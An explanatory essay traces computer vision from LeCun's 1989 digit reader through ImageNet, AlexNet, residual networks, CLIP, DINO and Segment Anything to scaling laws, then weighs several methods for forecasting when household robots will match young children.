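Meanwhile, a few researchers worked on networks that learned their own features. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima described the neocognitron, a network whose layers detected simple patterns and combined them into more complex ones. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a convolutional network with a similar structure to read handwritten digits from US ZIP codes.

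The network received each digit as a 16-by-16-pixel picture. Its first layer had filters, each a 5-by-5 grid of numbers. The network placed each filter over part of the picture, multiplied each number in the filter by the value of the pixel beneath it and added up the results, then repeated this across the whole picture. A filter that responded to a vertical stroke could therefore detect one anywhere in the picture. Later layers combined the responses, and the last layer gave a score for each digit from 0 to 9.

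The network learned its filters from examples instead of using ones designed by people. The filters started as random numbers. After each example, a procedure called backpropagation calculated how a small change to each number would affect the error, and the training program adjusted the numbers to reduce it. The network learned from 7,291 digits and misread about 5% of 2,007 new ones. By the late 1990s, banks were using its successors to read large numbers of cheques.

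Most vision researchers continued to design features by hand, but their approach was closely related to LeCun's. *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks* shows how to rewrite a part model as an equivalent convolutional network. People designed the gradient features in that network, whereas LeCun's network learned its features from examples.

### Why it took so long

There is strong evidence that hand-designed features held detection back. In 2010 Devi Parikh and Larry Zitnick compared people with standard learning algorithms on recognition tasks, to see whether people did better because of their features, their way of learning or the amount of data. They found no evidence that people learned better from the same features, and concluded that the choice of features mattered most. In 2013 Carl Vondrick and colleagues turned HOG features back into pictures. Many of a detector's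 false alarms looked like the target object in these pictures, even though they looked nothing like it in the original photographs. HOG had discarded the information needed to tell the false alarms from the real object, so more training on the same features could not have fixed those errors.

Lack of data was probably only part of the reason. VOC never had more than 11,540 training pictures, a tiny fraction of what a child sees by the age of three, and scores stopped rising in 2012, when the number of pictures also stopped growing. But existing detectors could make little use of more examples. In 2012 Xiangxin Zhu and colleagues found that detectors made up of several whole-object HOG templates improved very little beyond about ten templates with 100 examples each. Models with movable parts did better, but a larger collection alone would probably not have ended the plateau. More data would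 have helped a method that could learn its own features, such as a convolutional network, but few people were using such methods on photographs.

Computing power limited such networks more than it limited the part models. Training LeCun's 1989 network took three days, although it had fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers and its pictures had only 256 pixels. A photograph of 256 by 256 pixels has 256 times as many. Dan Cireșan and colleagues trained much larger convolutional networks on graphics processors and won a 2011 contest to recognise German traffic signs. Their system was right 99.46% of the time, compared with 98.84% for people. The basic method was more than 20 years old by then. But traffic signs are flat and have standard designs, so the result didn't show that the method would work for objects as varied as chairs.

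Each of these shortages also made the other harder to notice. A network that learns its own features needs both many labelled pictures and a lot of computation, so someone who had only one would have seen little benefit and had good reason to return to HOG.

Test collections could also make weak methods look strong. Caltech-101, a popular collection from the early 2000s, showed mostly centred objects in typical poses. In 2008 Nicolas Pinto and colleagues tested a simple model of the first stage of visual processing in the brain's cortex, which should have been poor at recognising objects. It beat the leading systems on Caltech-101 but failed to tell cars from planes once their position, size and angle varied realistically. In 2011 Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros trained a classifier to identify which of 12 collections a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by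 chance, so each collection had a recognisable style that a program could exploit.

Yet tests probably did more good than harm. *What can robotics research learn from computer vision research?* (2020) argues that strict evaluation is a major reason why vision later advanced faster than robotics. VOC's organisers kept the test answers secret and asked researchers to run each method on the test pictures only once. But a contest favours methods that others have already spent years refining. Everingham and colleagues warn against rejecting a new idea because of its first scores. They suspect that established methods had become too good for an original one to compete in the contest to label every pixel, which only three organisations entered in 2012.

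## What produced the rapid gains after 2012

In 2012 a convolutional network cut the winning error rate in the largest image-recognition contest from 25.8% to 16.4%, and by 2015 the rate was below 4%. The network's basic design was more than 20 years old, but by 2012 researchers had over a million labelled photographs, processors fast enough to train a large network on them, and better training methods.

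### ImageNet and its contest

Fei-Fei Li and colleagues released ImageNet in 2009. They took categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and collected pictures for them from search engines. They paid online workers to check whether each picture matched its category. By August 2014, ImageNet had 14.2 million pictures in 21,841 categories (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*).

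The annual contest, which began in 2010, used 1,000 of the categories and about 1.2 million training pictures, roughly 100 times as many as PASCAL VOC ever had. Each test picture had one correct label, but many showed several things, so a program could make five guesses per picture. A program's top-5 error is the share of pictures for which all five guesses were wrong.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Difference from the better human score (5.1%) |
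|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC, hand-designed features | 28.2% | +23.1 points |
| 2011 | Xerox, hand-designed features | 25.8% | +20.7 |
| 2012 | AlexNet, convolutional network | 16.4% | +11.3 |
| 2013 | Clarifai, convolutional networks | 11.7% | +6.6 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet, convolutional networks | 6.7% | +1.6 |
| 2015 | ResNet, convolutional networks | 3.6% | −1.5 |

The human score comes from one person, who practised on 500 pictures and then mislabelled 5.1% of 1,500 test pictures. A second person practised on only 100 and mislabelled 12.0% of 258. Two other systems had already reached error rates of 4.9% and 4.8% in 2015, before ResNet. But with only 1,500 test pictures, the 5.1% could easily be a point too high or too low, so nobody can say exactly when programs overtook the first person.

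The contest also tests knowledge that has little to do with eyesight. It includes about 120 breeds of dog, and Russakovsky and colleagues attribute 37% of the better annotator's errors to confusing similar breeds or species, and another 24% to not knowing that the right category was on the list. None of the annotator's errors came from failing to identify a small or thin object, such as a quill in someone's hand, but about 21% of GoogLeNet's did. A program could therefore beat a trained adult on ImageNet and still be worse at seeing what was in the picture.

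### What AlexNet put together

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe the 2012 winner, later known as AlexNet. AlexNet works like LeCun's digit reader but has 60 million adjustable numbers instead of fewer than 10,000.

A network of that size can memorise its training pictures instead of learning anything that applies to new ones. VOC's 11,540 pictures would have given it about 5,200 adjustable numbers per picture. ImageNet reduced this to 46, still enough for a lot of memorising, so the team took two further precautions. They trained the network on random 224-by-224-pixel sections of 256-by-256 pictures and on mirror images of those sections, which produced as many as 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 slightly different versions of each picture. They also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some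 layers at each training step, so that no unit can depend on particular other units.

Two other changes made training faster. Many earlier networks passed each unit's total through an S-shaped curve. Both ends of the curve are nearly flat, so a change in the input there hardly affects the output, and backpropagation has little to work with. AlexNet's units instead output

$$f(x)=\max(0,x),$$

which never flattens out for positive inputs. In a test on small pictures, a network with these units reached a given training error about six times as fast. The team also ran the calculations on two graphics cards made for video games, which took five to six days. Hardware ten times slower would have needed nearly two months for each attempt.

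None of these ingredients was enough by itself. The winners of 2010 and 2011 had as many pictures but used hand-designed features. Cireșan's team had fast convolutional networks in 2011 but used them on traffic signs, which vary much less than ImageNet's objects. Better training methods would have helped even in 1989, when LeCun built his digit network. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt that network and cut its error by about 60% with later methods, including dropout, on the same number of digits. But a network that small could not have learned 1,000 kinds of object.

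### Was 2012 a leap?

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* compares AlexNet's result with the progress between the 2010 and 2011 contests. The error fell by 2.4 points in 2011 and by 9.4 in 2012. At the earlier rate, the 2012 drop would have taken 3.9 years instead of one, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend.

The answer changes if progress is measured differently. Reducing the error rate from 50% to 49% is presumably easier than reducing it from 2% to 1%, so AI Impacts also used the logarithm and the reciprocal of the error rate, which both give more weight to improvements at low error rates.

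| Measure | Change in 2011 | Change in 2012 | Years ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | −2.4 points | −9.4 points | 3 |
| Logarithm (base 2) of 1/error | +0.13 | +0.65 | 4 |
| 1/error | +0.33 | +2.22 | 6 |

AI Impacts looked for jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. AlexNet doesn't qualify, but its gain did exceed several years of progress at that rate.

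But that trend is based on only two contests, which did not use all the same categories. The same calculation on the raw error rate would put AlexNet only 1.5 years ahead if the 2011 winner's error had been one point lower, and 6.4 years ahead if it had been one point higher. The best 2012 entry that used hand-designed features had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. If the trend includes that entry, the old methods improved by one point a year and AlexNet was almost ten years ahead.

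The 2012 contest began several years of rapid progress. The winning error rate fell by 9% of its previous value in 2011, 36% in 2012, 29% in 2013, 43% in 2014 and 46% in 2015. AlexNet's 2012 win brought the largest fall in percentage points, but the falls in 2014 and 2015 were proportionally larger.

### Finding objects and training deeper networks

Detection needs a box around each object, and such labels were scarce. R-CNN, the detector that Girshick and colleagues introduced in 2013, got round this by borrowing what a network had learned from ImageNet:

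1. A separate program proposes about 2,000 regions of the picture that might contain objects.
2. The detector stretches or shrinks each region to a standard size and runs it through a convolutional network.
3. Classifiers use the network's output to score the region for each kind of object.

R-CNN's network trained first on ImageNet's labels and then on VOC's boxes. R-CNN scored 53.3% on VOC 2012, where the best score had been about 41%. That gain of 12 points equals about two years of progress at the average pace of 2007 to 2011, or much more at the pace of the year before R-CNN, when scores were flat. On the 2007 test, a late version of the part model scored 33.7%. R-CNN scored 44.7% even without the second stage of training, so features learned for naming objects were already better for finding them than hand-designed ones. The second stage raised its score to 54.2%.

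Russakovsky and colleagues separated the effects of data and method in the contest's detection task, where the winning score rose from 22.6% in 2013 to 43.9% in 2014. The 2013 winner's system improved to 26.3% when it was trained on the larger 2014 collection. The same team's improved method scored 32.0% on that collection, and 35.4% when pictures from the classification task were added. The improved method raised the score somewhat more than either addition of data did.

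In 2015 the obstacle was that adding layers beyond a certain number made a network's results worse, even though more layers should let it combine simple patterns into more complex ones. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found that a plain 34-layer network had a higher error than an 18-layer one even on the pictures used to train them, so memorising those pictures wasn't the cause. Training the deeper network for three times as long did not fix the problem.

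A deeper network ought to do at least as well as a shallower one, since its extra layers could simply pass on what they receive. Ordinary layers apparently find even that hard to learn. He and colleagues therefore added a shortcut that carries the input $x$ past a small group of layers and adds it to their output $F(x)$:

$$y = F(x) + x.$$

To pass on the input unchanged, the layers now only have to output zero. The shortcuts add no adjustable numbers and almost no computation, yet they reversed the result. These are the errors when the network had only one guess:

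| | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Without shortcuts | 27.9% | 28.5% |
| With shortcuts | 27.9% | 25.0% |

A 152-layer residual network needed less computation than a popular 19-layer network from 2014, and a combination of six residual networks won the 2015 contest. A residual network also raised a detector's standard score from 21.2% to 27.2% on COCO, a harder collection than VOC.

### Learning from captions and from unlabelled pictures

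ImageNet's labels took years of paid work and covered a fixed list of categories. The web already contained hundreds of millions of pictures with text beside them. CLIP, which OpenAI described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), learned from 400 million pairs of pictures and text. It uses the matching method that Vong and colleagues later applied to one boy's recordings.

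After training, CLIP can classify pictures into categories nobody labelled for it. A program turns phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" into lists of numbers and chooses the phrase whose list is most like the picture's. An earlier attempt to recognise ImageNet's categories from web text, published in 2017, was right 11.5% of the time with one guess. CLIP was right 76.2% of the time, as often as a residual network trained on ImageNet itself. On other collections with the same kinds of object, CLIP was far ahead:

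| Test pictures | Residual network | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet, newly collected test pictures | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet (household objects at odd angles) | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |

CLIP may have been more robust because of the variety of its training pictures rather than because it learned from language. In 2022 Alex Fang and colleagues trained models on the same pictures with and without captions, and concluded that variety was the main cause. CLIP had probably also seen many sketches on the web, whereas the residual network had trained mostly on photographs.

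Meta's DINO models, first released in 2021, don't need captions either. Two copies of a network receive different sections of the same picture. One copy, the student, learns to match the output of the other, the teacher. The teacher's settings are a running average of the student's earlier ones. If one section shows a dog's head and the other its back, the student can match the teacher only by recording something the two sections have in common.

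According to *UltraBench 2* (2026), DINO learned from ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, DINOv2 (2023) from 142 million selected web pictures, and DINOv3 from 1.689 billion pictures in public Instagram posts. But *DINOv3* (2025) reports that long training of large models damaged their descriptions of individual patches, which matter for tracing outlines and judging depth. For example, two patches of a mug might start with a similarity of 0.9, while a patch of the mug and a patch of the table start with 0.2. If these drift to 0.6 and 0.5, the edge of the mug becomes hard to find, even though the model may still recognise the mug.

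The remedy compares all such similarities with those from an earlier stage of training. If each row of the table $X$ is the list for one patch, and $X_0$ is the earlier version, the extra training error is roughly

$$L = \lVert XX^{\top} - X_0X_0^{\top}\rVert^2.$$

The lists can change as long as patches that resembled each other still do. With this correction, DINOv3 achieved leading results on many tasks without further training of its encoder.

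### Outlines on request and answers in words

Tracing an object's exact outline by hand takes longer than drawing a box around it. Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM, 2023) outlines whatever a user clicks on or draws a box around, even if it has never seen that kind of object. Annotators corrected outlines that an early version suggested, and the model then trained on the corrections. The average time per outline fell from 34 to 14 seconds. At that rate, the final collection of 1.1 billion outlines would still have taken more than 2,000 person-years of full-time work, so the model produced over 99% of them automatically. With a single click per object, SAM did better than a leading earlier program on 16 of 23 image collections.

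SAM 2 (2024) added video. SAM 3 accepts a phrase or an example picture instead of a click, and finds every matching object. *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) explains that to "segment all ripe apples", the model must recognize ripeness, whereas a click only gives it a location. *SAM 3* (2025) reports that the model doubled the scores of earlier systems on a new test of this skill, which Meta created along with the model. SAM 3 still has trouble with specialist terms that its training didn't cover.

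Multimodal language models gained quickly because their main parts already existed. In 2023 Haotian Liu and colleagues connected a CLIP encoder to an existing language model. Their improved version, LLaVA-1.5, was trained on only 1.2 million examples in about a day on eight graphics processors, and it led on 11 tests. But models built this way also had the encoder's weaknesses. In 2024 Shengbang Tong and colleagues collected pairs of pictures that CLIP represents almost identically although people easily see the difference. People answered both questions about a pair correctly 95.7% of the time, compared with 38.7% for GPT-4V and 24.7% for LLaVA-1.5, whose score was about what guessing would produce. Newer models have better encoders, and some can also inspect a picture with code, which accounted for much of the 2026 rise in BabyVision scores.

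### Slow gains between the fast ones

Most improvement within each approach came from more data and larger networks, and it became steadily more expensive. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu trained residual networks on growing shares of ImageNet. With $D$ training pictures, the error with one guess followed a power law:

$$E = a\,D^{-0.309}$$

Doubling the data multiplies the error by $2^{-0.309} \approx 0.81$, and ten times as much data roughly halves it. A network with an error of 24% after training on 1.3 million labelled pictures would need 13 million to reach 12%, 130 million to reach 6% and 1.3 billion to reach 3%. The error must also level off at some point, because some of the test labels are wrong.

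By this formula, the shortcuts in the 34-layer network improved it about as much as 50% more training pictures would have. They lowered its error from 28.5% to 25.0% and added almost no computation.

The formula assumes that new pictures are as useful as the old ones, but they often are not. Earlier in 2017, Chen Sun and colleagues at Google trained a residual network on 300 million pictures with automatically generated labels, then on ImageNet. Its error fell from 22.5% to 20.8%, whereas the formula would have predicted about 4%.

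The DINO models also improved slowly as their training data grew. With a simple classifier on top of the encoder, their best published errors on ImageNet were about 19.9% for DINO, 13.5% for DINOv2 and 11.6% for DINOv3. From DINO to DINOv3, the number of training pictures grew 1,300-fold and the error fell by 42%, or about 5% per doubling of the pictures. The networks also grew enormously, so this figure overstates what the pictures alone contributed.

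Years of small gains on one test can also come from fitting models to that test's peculiarities. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test pictures for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new pictures, a drop equal to about five years of progress. But the order of the models hardly changed, and those with higher scores on the old pictures generally lost slightly less. If researchers had merely adapted their models to the old test, the newest models should have lost the most.

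Much of the drop probably occurred because the new pictures were harder. Annotators had agreed less often on what these pictures showed, and in 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues found a statistical error in the selection method meant to match agreement levels between the old and new pictures. After they corrected for it, the average drop shrank from 11.7 points to about 3.6. The progress was therefore mostly real, but ImageNet scores did not exactly predict accuracy even on very similar photographs.

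### Why the gains came in bursts

These cases suggest a general explanation. Data, computing power and methods improve at different times, and a field advances slowly while it lacks one of them. When someone supplies what is scarcest, the others become more useful as well. A simplified formula shows why the effect can be large:

$$E = E_0 + a\,D^{-0.3} + b\,C^{-0.3}$$

Here $D$ is the amount of data, $C$ is the computing power, $E_0$ is the error that neither can remove, and better methods lower $a$ and $b$. Suppose $E_0$ is 2 points, the shortage of data contributes 2, and the shortage of computing power contributes 20, for a total of 24. Ten times as much data removes about one point, while ten times as much computing power removes about ten, so someone who added only data would conclude that the approach had reached its limit.

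The experiments with residual networks are consistent with this. More training didn't fix the plain 34-layer network's problem, but changing the method by adding shortcuts between layers did. Kaiming He and colleagues then trained a 1,202-layer network with shortcuts on 50,000 small pictures. It made almost no errors on those pictures, but its error on new ones was 7.9%, compared with 6.4% for a 110-layer network. The shortcuts had made it possible to train very deep networks, but the small number of pictures now limited how well they did on new ones.

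Google's 300 million pictures provide a better test, because researchers later trained different networks on the same collection. In 2019 Alexander Kolesnikov and colleagues used it to train a much larger residual network, and the error on ImageNet was about 12.5%, compared with 20.8% two years earlier. The pictures were much more useful than the first attempt suggested, but only for a large enough network. Similarly, in 2020 the vision transformer, the patch-based design behind most current encoders, did worse than residual networks when trained on ImageNet alone but better when trained on the 300 million pictures.

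The explanation is still too easy to apply in hindsight, because whenever extra data brings little, a defender can say that something else must have been scarcer. The cases above are also mostly successes, and a fair test would include the many times someone supplied a missing ingredient and nothing improved. The 2014 detection results fit the explanation less well, since data and method each contributed several points and neither was clearly the bottleneck.

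This explanation would be stricter if researchers identified the scarce ingredient beforehand. They could vary data, network size and training method separately in small experiments and predict which would bring the largest gain at full scale. The explanation would be wrong if the predictions did no better than chance, or if large jumps often came when all three had been improving together. It would also be doubtful if a field received what researchers had identified as missing and still didn't improve.

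### Will vision remain a separate field?

In his influential essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that researchers should build in general ways of learning rather than their own discoveries about objects and space. Vision researchers seem to have moved in that direction. *Learning the Bitter Lesson* (2024) used language models to assess 20 years of titles and abstracts from CVPR, a leading vision conference, and found growing use of general learning methods and computing power. This trend shows what researchers chose to work on, but it doesn't establish that their choices caused the gains.

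Vincent Sitzmann, who leads a research group at MIT, takes the argument further in *The Bitter Lesson of Computer Vision*. He thinks vision will disappear as a separate field and become part of systems trained all the way from perception to action. In his view, researchers invented tasks such as classification, segmentation and 3D reconstruction because they couldn't yet train a robot directly. "Knowing what is where" doesn't specify what a program should output, whereas it's easy to tell whether a robot has emptied a dishwasher in an unfamiliar kitchen.

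His main example is 3D structure. A robot with a perfect 3D model of a room would still need another program to decide what to do, so he regards the model as an unnecessary step between picture and movement. He expects robots to form whatever internal description of space they need. He cites video models that draw a room from new viewpoints more convincingly than the 3D methods he had worked on. But a good picture is weaker evidence than a successful grasp, because a cup can look right in the picture and still be two centimetres out of place.

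Sitzmann acknowledges that the necessary data barely exists. Human drivers' actions can be recorded, but few people routinely control robot hands. Robots that explored by themselves, as toddlers do, could collect such data, but current methods would need far too many attempts and the robots could hurt someone. Woods (2026), in *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, bases his forecast on models that predict video, but Sitzmann doubts that these models will solve the problem and says they may not even be part of the solution.

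*The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (Brown University, February 2026) replies that action is only one use of vision. Engineers use it to measure parts, and biologists use it to track animals. Sitzmann's forecast could therefore be right about robots without applying to much of the rest of the field.

The reply also argues that 3D measurements are one more kind of data from which a general method can learn, because 3D structure is not a human invention like a hand-designed feature. Objects have shapes whether or not anyone describes them, and doctors treat a CT scan as raw data even though software has to reconstruct it. According to the reply, progress will probably require 3D data and perhaps touch, because ordinary single-camera video may never contain enough information about contact to teach a robot fine hand movements.

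According to a reply from Brown University, models may also need fewer examples when they train on 3D data. Image generators train on billions of pictures, while one generator of 3D objects trained on fewer than a million. These counts exaggerate the difference, because a program can render a single 3D object from hundreds of directions. The reply acknowledges that some of the 3D models also started from networks already trained on ordinary pictures.

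Both sides think robots lack the right data, but they disagree about which kind. Researchers could help settle this by training two versions of a robot model, one with 3D measurements and one with only camera images, on increasing amounts of practice. If the 3D version's advantage shrank towards zero, Sitzmann would probably be right that robots can learn the structure for themselves. In RoboDojo, the model with extra 3D training lost less of its score in changed scenes than the overall leader did. This slightly favours Brown's position, but the two models differed in too many other ways for the result to be decisive.

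## Forecasting when machines will match children in the physical world

By three or four, children can find their way around a cluttered house they have never entered and climb its stairs on two legs. By four, they can open a door with an unfamiliar handle and close it behind them. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, gives these as examples of what robots could not yet do. Forecasts of when a robot will cope with an ordinary home range from about 2030 to well after 2036, largely because forecasters extrapolate from different things.

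### Computing power

In 1988 Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but that nobody could give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. The usual explanation for this contrast, known as Moravec's paradox, is that seeing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning evolved only recently. People don't notice how much their brains do when they pick up a cup, so they underestimate how hard it is to build a machine that can do the same.

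The paradox suggests which abilities will come last, but not when. To get a date, Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated how much computing the brain does. He started with the retina, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. A retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

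$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9$$

instructions per second. Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 trillion instructions per second for the whole brain. Computers were getting cheaper so quickly that he expected a machine of that power to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

He was roughly right about the hardware. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for video games, went on sale in 2025 for about 2,000 dollars and performs around 100 trillion calculations per second. But the language models that placed only five dishes in 90 simulated dishwasher trials run on much more powerful machines.

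Moravec also estimated that 10 billion instructions per second would be enough for a simpler visual task, finding three-dimensional objects in clutter. Desktop computers reached that speed in about 2005, yet the best program in the 2007 PASCAL VOC contest scored only 17% at finding everyday objects in photographs. Moravec's estimates were for running a finished program, but the networks that later did well also needed a lot of computing power for training.

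The estimate for the whole brain is also uncertain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that he put it at 1 trillion operations per second in the 1970s, 10 trillion in the 1980s and 100 trillion in the 1990s. The last increase came from comparing the retina and the brain by volume instead of by number of neurons. He gave the retina's area as less than one square centimetre, but a human retina covers about 11. If the retina is a quarter of a millimetre thick, the brain has only about 5,500 times its volume, and the estimate falls to 5.5 trillion.

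Moravec saw Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as support for his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of that power, and he thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency, so many other results would have fitted his estimate just as well.

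In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith reviewed several ways of making the estimate and arrived at a range of $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per second. The top of this range is 10,000 times the bottom. If the computing power available at a given price doubles every two years, getting from the bottom to the top takes about 27 years.

Moravec's doctoral adviser, John McCarthy, thought that computers were already fast enough in the 1970s and that the field lacked ideas. He joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Robots still can't match children even though the hardware now exists, so McCarthy seems to have been right that computing power alone would not be enough. But the convolutional networks of 2012 used an idea from the 1980s that had needed faster processors, so he was probably wrong that computing power hardly mattered.

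### Bees and vision models

Another way to relate brains to computers is to find an animal and a machine that do the same visual task. Honeybees are good candidates because they have only about a million neurons and can learn to tell pictures apart. In 2004 Shaowu Zhang and colleagues trained bees in a maze. Each bee saw a sample picture and then chose among four others, of which only the matching one led to sugar water. During training, the matching picture was identical to the sample. When it instead showed only the same kind of thing, such as another landscape, the bees still chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

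In a similar test for machines, a network gets one small photograph of each of five kinds of thing and then has to classify a new photograph. Kwonjoon Lee and colleagues reached 72.8% on such a test in 2019. The bees' 60% with four choices would correspond to about 55% with five. The parts of a bee's brain that handle vision and learning perform something like 4 billion operations per second. A choice takes perhaps five seconds, or 20 billion operations, while the network needs about 20 million per picture, a thousandth as many.

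This suggests that a machine could match an animal with far less computing power than the animal's brain has, but the comparison is unfair to the bees:

- The pictures filled so little of a bee's view that it probably saw them at about 20 by 20 pixels.
- The network can only sort pictures, whereas the bee also had to fly through two small openings and land on a tube.
- The bees learned the matching task in about 80 rewarded visits each, while the network trained on 38,400 photographs.

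The estimate of a bee's computing power could also be wrong by a factor of 100 or more.

Even so, such a comparison can greatly change a forecast. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra used the brain's computing power to estimate when AI would transform the economy, and her median date was about 2050. If machines need only a thousandth of the brain's computing power, the same model gives about 2035. A more cautious adjustment gives about 2045. Household robots would also need hands and practice, so these dates don't apply to them.

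### How long tests last

Forecasters can also look at how long it took machines to match people on earlier tests:

| Test | Launched | Machines roughly matched people | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1998 | 2012 | 14 years |
| ImageNet contest | 2010 | 2015 | 5 years |
| VQA v2 (questions about photographs) | 2017 | 2021 | 4 years |
| MMMU (university-level questions about images) | 2023 | 2025 | 1.5 years |

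On BabyVision, models that could run code came within four points of adults in about six months, though unaided models were still far behind. If tests of household robots follow the same pattern, machines will beat those tests within a year or two.

The household challenges that Physical Intelligence's robots attempted were indeed met that quickly. The challenges' designer told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with only cameras and simple grippers. But the robots succeeded only about half the time, and a household would want a much higher success rate.

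The table also leaves out tests that machines have not yet beaten, such as IntPhys 2. Nobody knows how long those will last, and omitting them makes the typical lifetime look shorter than it is.

Robot tests will probably last longer, for practical reasons. A company can run all 250 questions of a quiz in parallel and, for many kinds of puzzle, generate unlimited practice. With a robot, someone usually has to put everything back after each attempt. Understanding Robots reports that the start-up Pantograph needed a day and a half for 160 trials, even with six robots.

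Proving that a robot is reliable takes even longer. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, researchers need about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure. At Pantograph's pace, that would take four weeks for one task in one place.

People behave in surprising ways that a fixed quiz doesn't include. Fetch Robotics tested its warehouse robots in a simulation in which workers always walked to the nearest robot. Real workers didn't always do this, and the small difference greatly affected how well the robots' software performed.

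Robotics also lacks a general score whose trend a forecaster could extend. Robot companies often train for particular tasks, and success at one task poorly predicts success at another, even a closely related one. In 2020, *What can robotics research learn from computer vision research?* contrasted vision research, which presents its results as "bold numbers", with robotics, which presents them as videos. The contrast still holds for the leading American robot companies, because almost nobody outside them has tested their best models.

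### Waiting for the next leap

If robots need a leap like that of 2012, a forecaster can estimate how soon one will come from how often leaps have come before. Suppose that they arrive at random, at an average rate of $r$ per year. Divide the next $T$ years into $n$ short periods, each with a chance of $rT/n$ of bringing a leap. The chance that none of them does is $(1-rT/n)^n$, which approaches $e^{-rT}$ as the periods get shorter. The chance of at least one leap is therefore

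$$P = 1 - e^{-rT}.$$

Three leaps in 15 years give a rate of 0.2 per year and a 63% chance of another within five years. Four leaps in 60 years give only 28%. Someone could defend either count, or several others:

| What counts as a leap | Number | Chance of another within five years |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CLIP and the 2026 gains from running code on pictures | 3 in 15 years | 63% |
| The same three and the 2001 face detector, counted from 1966 | 4 in 60 years | 28% |
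| AlexNet alone, counted from 1966 | 1 in 60 years | 8% |
| The first three, R-CNN, residual networks and Segment Anything | 6 in 15 years | 86% |

The starting date matters as much as the list. Starting the count in 2012 raises the rate because a leap occurred that year. If the count starts in 2013, the first row has two leaps in 14 years, and the chance falls to 51%.

Even if everyone agreed on the three leaps, their rate would be very uncertain because there are so few of them. The standard 95% range for a count of three puts the chance of another leap within five years anywhere from 19% to 95%.

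The formula also treats leaps as independent and their rate as constant. Many more people work on vision now than in 1990, which is a reason to use the recent rate. But R-CNN and residual networks built on AlexNet, so one new idea may produce several leaps, and the next such idea may take a long time to arrive.

A new leap might not help robots much, either. If only one leap in four improved the handling of objects, the 63% would shrink to 22%. If robots needed two more leaps rather than one, it would shrink to 26%, because the chance of at least two is

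$$1 - e^{-rT}(1 + rT).$$

The calculation is therefore better at exposing disagreements about what counts as a leap than at producing a date.

### Hours of robot practice

Language models learned from text that people had already written, but hardly anyone had recorded the hand movements needed to load a dishwasher. In 2025 the roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated that a person would need 100,000 years to read the text used to train large language models, and called robotics' shortage of training data a 100,000-year gap.

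Collections of robot training data are growing quickly. In 2024, researchers at 13 institutions released DROID, a set of 350 hours of robot practice that took them a year to collect. Also in 2024, Physical Intelligence trained its π0 model on about 10,000 hours. In November 2025, the robotics company Generalist AI said it had 270,000 hours of recordings and was adding 10,000 a week. That total is about 20 times the number of hours a child has been awake by her third birthday. These collections contain different kinds of recordings, so comparing their sizes doesn't give a growth rate. If Generalist kept adding 10,000 hours a week, its total would nearly triple in the first year but grow by only about two-thirds in the second.

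The variety of the recordings matters as well as their length. In 2024, Fanqi Lin and colleagues used more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 trials on real robots to measure how performance grows with data. Performance with new objects in new places improved roughly as a power law with the number of places and objects in the training data. More demonstrations with the same objects in the same place soon stopped helping. Robots trained on data that four people collected in one afternoon succeeded about 90% of the time on two simple tasks in new places.

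Results from homes also suggest that varied training data helps. Rivière and Denain report that a Physical Intelligence model trained with data from about 104 homes did nearly as well in new homes as a version trained in the test homes. Difficult movements need much more training, though. Google DeepMind's robot learned to lace shoes from 2,000 demonstrations of an easy version of the task and succeeded 70% of the time. On a messier version, it succeeded only 40% of the time after 3,000 demonstrations.

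Generalist has reported that its models' errors in predicting the next movement also follow a power law as training data grows. But a lower prediction error doesn't translate directly into finished chores. Suppose that a robot's failure rate falls in proportion to $D^{-\alpha}$, where $D$ is the amount of training data. Figure's robots failed at 44% of their chores in unfamiliar homes. To reduce this to 5%, the company would have to multiply its data by

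$$\left(\frac{44}{5}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 1, it needs about 9 times as much data. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, it needs 77 times as much, and if $\alpha$ is 0.3, about the value for ImageNet, 1,400 times as much. A company that doubled its useful data every year would take about 3, 6 or 10 years, respectively, to reach these amounts. The value of $\alpha$ for whole household chores is still unknown, so this method cannot yet show which of these times is most likely.

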